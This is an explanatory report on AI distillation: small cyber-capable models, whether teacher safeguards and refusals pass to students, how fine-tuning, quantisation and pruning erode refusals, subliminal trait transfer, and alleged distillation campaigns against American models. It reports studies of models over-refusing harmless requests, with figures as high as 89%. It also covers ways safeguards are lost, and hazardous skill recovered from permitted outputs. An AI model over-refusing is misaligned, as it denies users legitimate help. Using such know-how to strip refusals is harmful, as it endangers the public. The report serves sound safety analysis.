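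Microsoft's result is harder to interpret because it belongs to a system of more than 100 agents that includes the small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) reports that the system scored 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past software flaws. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has 5 billion active parameters, according to Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*, and descends from the company's own coding model. Microsoft told SecurityWeek that the small model is meant to handle up to 90% of the tasks, while the much larger GPT-5.4 handles the hardest 10%.

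In CyberGym, the model also receives a description of each flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program, so the benchmark tests reproducing flaws more than discovering them. Microsoft's score counts any crash, including one from a different flaw. Frontier models already score above 95% under that rule, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The claim that the small model halves the system's cost is more informative than the 96% score.

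### Small models after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A prominent example was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which runs its own flaw-finding system, set out to show that much smaller models could find the same flaw. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models he tried found it, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters.

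Fort had given the models the vulnerable function, though, and told them which part of it came from the network. A reader then pointed out that one model also reported a flaw in the repaired code. When Fort ran six models three times on both the vulnerable and repaired versions, all six found the real flaw every time, but only one cleared the repaired code every time, and three never did. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, one of eight models explained it fully.

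The follow-up, *System Over Model*, was a much better test. Fort used a simple program to feed some 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core to GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, one at a time and with no hint about which mattered. This produced hundreds of candidate bugs. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. He also ran three open-weight models three times each on the file with the Mythos flaw, and they found it in one, two and three runs respectively. The weekend's experiments cost under $100 in total. Fort concedes that the scanner reliably caught only a handful of the flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

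An outside check supports part of this. The security blogger clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the same scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Neither model reported the flaw at first. One of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, produced 30 findings, only one of which was a real defect, and it was a different flaw. But when clearbluejar rescanned the file containing the original flaw, Gemma caught it in all 17 runs. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw cut the 30 findings to 5.

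Critics remain. A comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites an experiment by the security company Semgrep in which even frontier models missed the showcase flaws without hints, and notes that Fort's follow-up rediscovered only the easier one. The disagreement is probably about the set-up. A program that visits every file removes the need for a model that knows where to look, and its instructions were tuned for the class of flaw in question. Small models can evidently recognise many flaws if something else does the searching, at the price of a great many false alarms. Epoch AI thinks that fewer false alarms may be Mythos's main advantage in finding flaws. (None of these tests isolates distillation, since the models differ in how their makers trained them.)

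### Style or substance?

In 2023, many groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that these models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested this claim with imitation models of up to 13 billion parameters. The models copied ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters thought them competitive with it. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, they barely improved on their base models unless the training data closely covered the task.

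Training on reasoning traces gave smaller models more than the larger model's style. DeepSeek-R1's 8-billion-parameter student improved greatly on the AIME, a mathematics competition where each answer is a number, so imitating style alone could not have raised its score. Base models had also seen more mathematics and code by then, so they had more latent ability for the traces to bring out.

The old criticism still applies to knowledge, as Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning shows. On a test that estimates how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of a reference model, it scored 62.6%, while Meta's chat model built on the same base scored 25.4%. Yet it did slightly worse than Meta's model on general knowledge (68.3 against 69.8), writing short programs (79.9 against 82.3) and competition mathematics (43.3 against 47.9), so anyone who judged it by conversation would overrate it. Gudibande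 and colleagues also found that copying one specific behaviour is far easier than matching a model broadly, which is a concern if that behaviour is dangerous.

### When the teacher is too strong

The capacity gap also affects students that learn from reasoning traces. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) found that students of up to about 3 billion parameters did not consistently gain from long reasoning traces or from larger teachers. They did better when trained on shorter, simpler traces. Training on a mix of long and short traces, or of traces from stronger and weaker teachers, worked better than training on either kind alone.

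This fits Mistral's trouble with fine-tuning its 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces. A 7-billion-parameter model, VulnLLM-R, had similar trouble. Nie and colleagues trained it first on its teachers' full reasoning and then on summaries of that reasoning. The summaries made it more accurate and much faster, apparently because it stopped overthinking, and shortened its answers to an average of 362 tokens. Telling the teachers to reason briefly had not worked, and cutting their reasoning off partway had given the student broken examples. The learning gap therefore depends partly on how the trainer prepares the material, and a skilled trainer can narrow it.

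### Long and unfamiliar tasks

Kang and colleagues' results also show where small agents fall short of their teacher. The table below shows each student's score, with both aids, divided by the teacher's score on the same test. The students trained only on questions from the first test.

| Student | Familiar questions, two facts to combine | Unfamiliar questions, two facts | Unfamiliar questions, two to four facts |
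|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 59% | 63% | 22% |
| 1.5B | 81% | 67% | 37% |
| 3B | 88% | 82% | 63% |
| 7B | 96% | 91% | 77% |

Most student models did slightly worse on unfamiliar questions, and all of them had a much larger drop on longer chains. The comparison with the teacher favors the students, because they had eight drafts at each step and the teacher had one. Kang and colleagues noticed that small agents tend to keep relying on the first document they retrieve, even when it lacks the answer, while larger ones search again.

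Small differences in reliability grow quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a teacher gets 99.5% of its steps right and a student 98%, and any error fails the task. On a five-step task they succeed 98% and 90% of the time, so the student looks almost as good. On a hundred-step task those rates fall to 61% and 13%. Real agents can recover from some errors, so this example exaggerates the drop, but it explains why short benchmarks make small models look closer to large ones than they are. VulnLLM-R shows the same weakness in code, where it missed flaws that depended on how distant parts of a program interact.

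Turning a flaw into a working attack is one of the longer tasks. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that mostly measure this skill. Its lead in finding flaws is much less clear. The small models in Fort's first test could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none suggested the step that made Mythos's attack work, and nobody tested the alternatives they gave.

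Large distilled models do better than small ones. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a distilled model. Given a program's source code and a description of the flaw, it built a working exploit in 29 of 51 riskier tasks. Much of the dangerous skill can evidently survive distillation, but so far the evidence for the hardest part comes from large models that need powerful hardware, not from models that fit on a laptop.

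### What quantisation costs

Someone who runs a model at home will probably quantise it first, rounding its numbers so that each takes fewer bits, so what matters is how much skill remains afterwards. In Clearbluejar's re-test, Gemma 4 31B found the flaw in 17 runs, 12 with a hosted version and 5 with a local copy quantised to 4 bits per number. The local copy succeeded every time, but five runs are weak evidence, because a model that found the flaw only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

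Recognising a flaw in a single file is also a short task, and rounding may do more damage on long ones. If rounding lowered the reliability of each step from 99.5% to 99%, the change would barely show in a short test, but under the same simple assumptions, success on a hundred-step task would fall from 61% to 37%.

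## Do a teacher model's safeguards pass to its student?

Most of a teacher model's safeguards do not pass to its student. The host of a commercial model applies classifiers, monitoring and account bans outside the model itself, so a student never receives them. A student can learn to refuse dangerous requests, but only if its training data include refusals, and most distillation data include few. Further training also tends to weaken the base model's existing tendency to refuse. The size of this loss varies widely between models, and a developer can often restore the refusals with a small amount of extra training.

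### Safeguards outside the model

A filter outside the model can provide much of a service's protection, as DeepSeek's own service shows. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, software compares each question with a list of risky keywords. If one matches, another model, DeepSeek-V3, checks the question and answer against eleven safety rules, and the service can withdraw the answer. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them. With the filter, that fell to 8.5%, but the share of questions flatly rejected rose from 5.6% to 27.3%.

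Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter. This is true of every open-weight model, distilled or not, so the loss comes from releasing the weights, not from distillation. A company that distils a rival's model and keeps the student on its own servers has to build its own filters.

### Why refusals go missing

Refusals are part of the model itself, so they could in principle pass to a student. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, says models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, made a similar claim in a brief issued the same day. Both organisations reason from how distillation works, and neither gives a refusal rate for any distilled model.

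The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A student that learns from its teacher's probabilities trains to reduce the KL divergence between them, averaged (𝔼) over the questions *x* in a training set *D*:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The loss compares the student with the teacher only on the training questions. Someone who wants a coding model will train on coding problems, which don't trigger refusals from the teacher. The student could match the teacher perfectly on every one and still write a phishing email that the teacher would refuse to write. Training on the teacher's written answers has the same limitation, and a trainer who keeps only the answers that pass a test will also discard any refusals.

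That leaves the student with the refusals it started with, and distillation can weaken these. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models that already refused most harmful requests to match larger, safety-trained models of the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. After training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama complied with 39.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, up from 12.2%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen rose from 17.7% to 30.8%. On another test, SORRY-Bench, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. The effect varied by test, and none of the three models complied with more than 6% of the requests in a third, AdvBench.

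The teacher's safeguards didn't pass to the student, because no training question called for a refusal. But the teacher wasn't what weakened the student's own safeguards, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions left Gemma complying with 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than distillation did.

The size of the loss also depended on whether the training text included the special markers that chat models use to show where each speaker's turn begins. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out, Qwen stayed at 17.8% on HarmBench and Gemma at 19.2% on SORRY-Bench, though both gained less in usefulness. Llama still rose to 29.8% on HarmBench. A developer could easily make this formatting choice without thinking of it as a safety decision.

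### What happened to DeepSeek-R1's students

The six R1 students from January 2025 have been measured well, but they are a poor test of whether safety training transfers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that R1 had a late stage of reinforcement learning in which a separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, scored R1's answers for safety. DeepSeek made the students' roughly 800,000 training samples before that stage, so the samples could not pass on anything R1 learned during it. DeepSeek documents no such stage for the students themselves. Its breakdown of the samples lists mathematics, code, science, logic and a general category, but no safety category.

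Five of the six students probably also had few refusals to lose, because they started from base models that had not been trained as assistants. The 70-billion-parameter student started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which was already a finished assistant, so it is the only one that allows a fair comparison of before and after. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the teacher, this student and Llama 3.3 70B in English. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the student and Llama 3.3 70B in Chinese. The teacher's score on the same Chinese test comes from an earlier paper, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

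| Test | Figure shown | Starting model (Llama 3.3 70B) | Student (70B) | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | Safe answers | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | Safe answers | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | Safe answers | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing a victim in conversation | Conversations with no attack | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
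| Risky questions in Chinese | Refusals | 52.5% | 55.1% | 67.6% |

In English, the student was less safe than its starting model, Llama, on all four tests, and by a wide margin when it could run code. Its cyberattack score had little room to fall, since Llama gave safe answers to only about a quarter of those requests, and the teacher, R1, did far worse. OpenAI's o3-mini, a closed model from the same period, gave safe answers to 80.9% of the cyberattack requests and avoided phishing in 95.0% of conversations. On these two tests, safety depended far more on the choice of developer than on distillation.

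The student's harmful answers were also more useful to a wrongdoer than Llama's. Zhou and colleagues had a model grade the persuasive skill shown in the phishing conversations from 0 to 5. Llama averaged 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1, the teacher, 2.89. Distillation had passed on some of R1's persuasive skill as well as its tendency to comply with harmful requests.

In Chinese, the same student became slightly safer. It refused a little more often, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distillation data helped Llama understand the questions, because the model had seen little Chinese in pretraining.

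Their headline result compares all six students with the assistant versions of their base models. On average, refusals fell from 60.7% to 59.4% and harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. But according to DeepSeek's own list, five of the students were not trained from those assistant versions, so the average can't show what distillation did to them.

### Refusals after compression

Quantisation and pruning can weaken refusals without any new training. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews the research on quantisation and concludes that it usually makes models less safe, with exceptions. One exception is Hong and colleagues' 2024 finding that storing each number in 4 bits sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser rounding. By contrast, *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a model that refused to write a phishing template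 at full precision but wrote one after 4-bit quantisation, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

The evidence on pruning points more clearly to harm. In the same paper, setting 10% of the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama to zero reduced its refusals by 9%, and setting 20% to zero reduced them by 14%. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports on harsher pruning, which removed whole layers from small models. These models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests before pruning, depending on the model family, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

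The researchers then repaired the pruned models by distillation, with the unpruned original as the teacher. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests, but also 51% of harmless ones. When the repair data included safety examples, the student recovered both behaviors, even with only a million tokens of training. Without those examples, the student refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. Because the teacher was the same both times, this is good evidence that refusals transfer only when the training questions call for them. It also shows that a student copies a teacher's unnecessary refusals as readily as its useful ones.

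*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a way of pruning a model that chooses which parts to remove so that the model gives fewer unsafe answers.

### Putting refusals back

Because refusals are learned behaviour, distillation can also supply them. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave R1 harmful requests and instructed it to refuse clearly if it detected a risk. Without that instruction, R1 often identified the danger in its reasoning but complied anyway. The team discarded every response that wasn't an explicit refusal and trained R1's students for a single pass on the remaining 15,000 reasoning traces, less than 2% of the number of samples DeepSeek had originally used to distil those students.

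| R1 student | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 12.1 → 10.2 |
| 7B | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 34.3 → 30.7 |
| 8B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 33.1 → 30.1 |
| 14B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 51.8 → 50.0 |
| 32B | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 53.0 → 52.4 |

The harmless requests in this test only sound dangerous. For example, R1's 70-billion-parameter student wrongly refused to tell Zhou and colleagues about Harry Potter's criminal history. A 7-billion-parameter assistant that refuses 89% of such requests would annoy most users, so the repair was a poor trade-off for the smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its coding skill and became much safer, though disguised requests still got through more often than plain ones.

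Other repairs reduced usefulness less. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to cut the 70-billion-parameter student's harmful answers on HarmBench from 21.8% to 0.5%. The student's score fell by one point on a hard science test and rose from 67.1% to 74.2% on the AIME mathematics competition. In the Chinese tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the six students on about 50,000 samples that mixed safety examples with general reasoning. Refusals rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%, and coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

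Training a student model on a cautious teacher's answers can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages, hoping to pass on its refusals. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. After training, the rate of unsafe answers on that test rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. It also rose from 12.5% to 13.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but that change was too small to be significant.

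The team suspects three causes that compound one another. It puts the most weight on catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task erases what a model had learned before. The students may also have magnified the teacher's occasional lapses. The third possible cause, which the team tested directly, is the kind of answer it collected. A grading model classed 57% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject that stopped short of anything harmful. A small student may learn from the borderline answers to engage with dangerous topics without learning where to stop. When the team removed those answers, safety declined less or even improved. This fits the success of *RealSafe-R1*, whose data contained only explicit refusals. The starting points also differed, since R1's students refused so little to begin with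 that they had more room to improve than Gemma, which had more safety to lose.

Qwen3-8B's score before this experiment is evidence that refusals can survive distillation. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that Alibaba distilled this model from a much larger Qwen3 without any reinforcement learning, yet it gave unsafe answers less than half as often as the Llama model. Alibaba was making a general assistant for release under its own name, so it had reason to include refusals in the training data, whereas someone distilling only coding skill has no such reason. A developer copying another company's model may even seek out particular refusals. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

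Newer methods try to restore refusals without touching other skills. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) starts with a specialised model that has lost its refusals and gives it two teachers. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\big[D(p_{\text{safe}}, q)\big]}_{\text{restore refusals}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{tasks}}\big[D(p_{\text{skilled}}, q)\big]}_{\text{keep the skill}}$$

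where *D* measures the difference between two distributions. On harmful requests the student learns from the original model, from before the refusals disappeared. On ordinary tasks it learns from the specialised model, which is the student's own starting point, so it has little reason to change there.

All of these repairs depend on a developer who is willing to make them. They weaken the claim that distilled models inevitably lack refusals, but they don't stop someone who wants a model without refusals, because whoever holds the weights controls any further training.

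### Dangerous skill from permitted answers

A teacher's refusals are at best a partial barrier to a student acquiring dangerous skills. They leave the student no dangerous answers to train on, but it can still learn some of the skill from permitted ones. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that students trained only on permitted outputs recovered about 40% of a capability gap in a hazardous area of chemistry.

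A teacher's safeguards are probably weaker still as a barrier in computer security, where the answers they permit about finding and fixing flaws are dual-use. VulnLLM-R, the 7-billion-parameter model that finds software flaws, learned from this kind of defensive material. A teacher that refused to provide any of it would be useless to people who fix software.

Results are more hopeful for unlearning, which is further training meant to remove one ability from a finished model. Unlearning often hides the ability without erasing it, so a little retraining brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) distilled unlearned models into students whose weights started out wholly or partly random. The students learned the abilities their teachers still showed, and the unwanted one became much harder to restore.

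Distillation can leave an ability behind if two conditions hold. The teacher's outputs must no longer reveal the ability, and the student must start without it. Outputs can reveal more than the training examples show. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the probabilities from a digit-reading network taught a student about threes, though the student had never seen one. A developer distilling its own model can meet both conditions, but a copier normally starts from someone else's open-weight base model, which may already hold the dangerous knowledge unless its developer kept such material out of pretraining.

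Distillation can also pass on traits, possibly including harmful ones, that nobody could spot in the training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the lists never mentioned animals.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues explain that when the two share starting weights, a small training step towards imitating the teacher on any text also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. An open-weight Qwen model trained on Claude's answers is therefore unlikely to pick up hidden traits, good or bad, by this route. Transfer is more likely when a laboratory distils one version of its own model into another, and checking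 the training text for harmful content wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

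## How much do today's open-weight models owe to distillation?

Most of today's leading open-weight models owe something to distillation, because their developers use it on their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used distillation to combine its own specialist models into DeepSeek-V4. How much these models owe to American ones is far less certain. Several Chinese laboratories very probably trained on American outputs, and some Chinese researchers have published papers about doing so, but there is no good public measurement of how much the models improved as a result. The best open-weight models still lag behind closed ones. In mid-2026, their computer-security skills roughly matched those of closed models from four to seven months earlier.

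### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, focused on agentic coding and tool use; over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, on subjects including coding, tool use, data analysis and agents that operate a computer; and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek, mostly about reasoning. Eleven days earlier, in a memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

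Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba involve many more exchanges. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the first accusation at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts the second at over 151 million between May and July. The two periods overlap by five weeks, so some exchanges may appear in both counts. At the second rate of about 1.6 million a day, Alibaba would have matched the February total for all three laboratories in ten days.

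These numbers are hard to convert into an amount of training data because Anthropic doesn't say how long an exchange is. A coding agent sends the model a new request at every step. If a typical task takes 50 steps and each counts as an exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 260,000 trajectories, or records of whole tasks. Ai2 started from 72,000 trajectories when it built SERA, its cheap coding agent, so 260,000 would be plenty to train one.

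DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look small by comparison. They are less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Some of them also had a different purpose, which was to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek could then use reinforcement learning to reward its own model for answers that Claude would grade highly. A grade contains much less information than a worked solution, though it can still pull a model towards Claude's idea of a good answer. (Small numbers don't rule out a large effect, since the s1 team taught a model to reason at length with 1,000 examples.)

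Some of the traffic may not have been for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own software development. The traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A programmer whose coding agent sends a request every half-minute would reach that in a working day. Anthropic also bases its conclusion on other evidence, including huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at a few narrow skills. It reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, but this is weaker evidence because ordinary programmers also switch to better models quickly.

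In their September advisory, the three American agencies accused the three companies that Anthropic had named in February, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They say that StepFun copied coding and agentic skills for its Step 4 model, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Their boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI, not a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of how much the companies wanted the data but don't show how much their models gained from it.

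### Could the named teachers have trained R1?

The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. Some of these came out too late to have been used to train V3. The table compares the release dates of all twelve with that of R1, which came out in January 2025.

| Teacher on the agencies' list | Public release | Available before R1? |
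|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Perhaps |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
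| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At least nine of the twelve models listed came out too late to have been used to train the original R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also falls outside the agencies' own dates, because it came out in September, later than "mid-2025". OpenAI never sold models called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano, so the list has errors in names as well as dates.

The agencies may have meant the whole V3 and R1 families. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, and could have trained them on outputs from most of the later teacher models. If so, the accusation may well be true, but it would not explain the earlier model that made DeepSeek famous.

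R1's distinctive skill was long step-by-step reasoning. The early teachers, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, explain little of it because neither was a reasoning model. OpenAI did have a reasoning model by then, o1, but it hid the full reasoning from users, and the agencies don't list o1 among DeepSeek's teachers. DeepSeek may have used GPT-4o's answers to improve R1's general knowledge or writing, but R1's reasoning must have come from somewhere else, most likely DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning.

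### Eighteen days of Fable 5

The accusation against Kimi K3 depends on a much shorter period. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build K3. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew. The agencies repeated the claim in September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

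According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable on 9 June and withdrew it on 12 June, when the American government placed export controls on it. Access returned on 1 July, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. By then, Fable had been available for about 18 days. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, counted only from July and joked that the company had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", as quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

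The joke is a good argument against the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, since nobody could have pretrained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in that time. It doesn't rule out the narrower claim that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in the last round of training, because fine-tuning takes much less computation. Training the student in the earlier worked example would take 100 chips about 17 hours. K3 would need far more computation than that, but a laboratory able to pretrain such a model has far more than 100 chips. Collecting the data was feasible too, since 18 days at the rate Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would produce nearly 30 million exchanges.

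Distilling Fable could therefore have refined K3 but not given it its basic capabilities. Older models could have contributed more, because Moonshot had longer to distill them. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 among the models that Moonshot distilled, and all three had been available for most of a year.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, adds a little support to the accusation against Moonshot. It includes one case of unauthorised distillation involving Fable or the closely related Mythos models, which is what we would expect if the accusation were true. The count alone doesn't prove that Moonshot was responsible or that the outputs went into K3.

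### One factor among several

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said they "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard. It pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and to Chinese models that already lead the world in some respects. It also said many American companies distil Chinese models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, after the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

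The Ministry is right that distillation goes in both directions. SERA and VulnLLM-R, the small model that looks for software flaws, were both distilled from Chinese models. But those teacher models were open-weight, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. The argument about short intervals holds for Fable and K3, but not for the older teacher models.

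There is public evidence that some Chinese models were trained on the outputs of American ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several coding agents should divide up a problem, then trained a smaller model on the plans.

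These papers are better evidence than the accusations, because the researchers had no reason to say they had distilled American models if they hadn't. But a research project that uses ten thousand examples is much smaller than the training of a flagship model. The papers therefore show that distilling American models is common in China, but not that the best Chinese models depend on it.

An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a number, and both could be right, since the largest of several factors could still account for less than half of the progress.

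To measure how much a model owes to distillation, a laboratory would have to train it twice, once with the outputs of American models and once without, and compare the results. Only the companies accused of distillation could do this, and they have little reason to publish the answer, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

Original engineering is one clue that distillation does not account for all the progress in open-weight models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes how Moonshot lets each block of layers in the network draw on the outputs of earlier blocks. In the company's experiments, a model built this way matched a standard one with 20% less training computation. That saving comes from the network's design, so training on Claude's answers could not have produced it.

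In *On Kimi K3*, however, the blogger thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled" and guessed that it was about six months behind the best closed models, with its pretraining further behind than its later training. Distillation would produce this pattern, because a teacher model's answers mostly improve the later stages. So would the chip shortage that Chinese companies face because of American export controls, since pretraining needs the most computing power.

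Most plausibly, outputs from American models saved several Chinese companies time in coding, tool use and reasoning, and the companies' own work on pretraining, design and reinforcement learning accounts for most of the rest of their progress. Both sides have an interest in saying otherwise. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that observers who overlook distillation wrongly take China's progress as a sign that the controls have failed. The Chinese government would like the world to see the progress as home-grown.

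### Four to seven months behind

It is easier to measure how close open-weight models have come to closed ones than to explain how they got there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the release date of each open-weight model with that of the closed model it matched. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two of the strongest open-weight models of the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

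AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding flaws, exploiting them and breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for technically minded beginners, 25 for people with one to three years of security experience, 19 for those with three to ten years and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

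The second kind was a simulated network that the model had to break into and move through by itself. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks: similar to | Gap | Simulated network: similar to | Gap |
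|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

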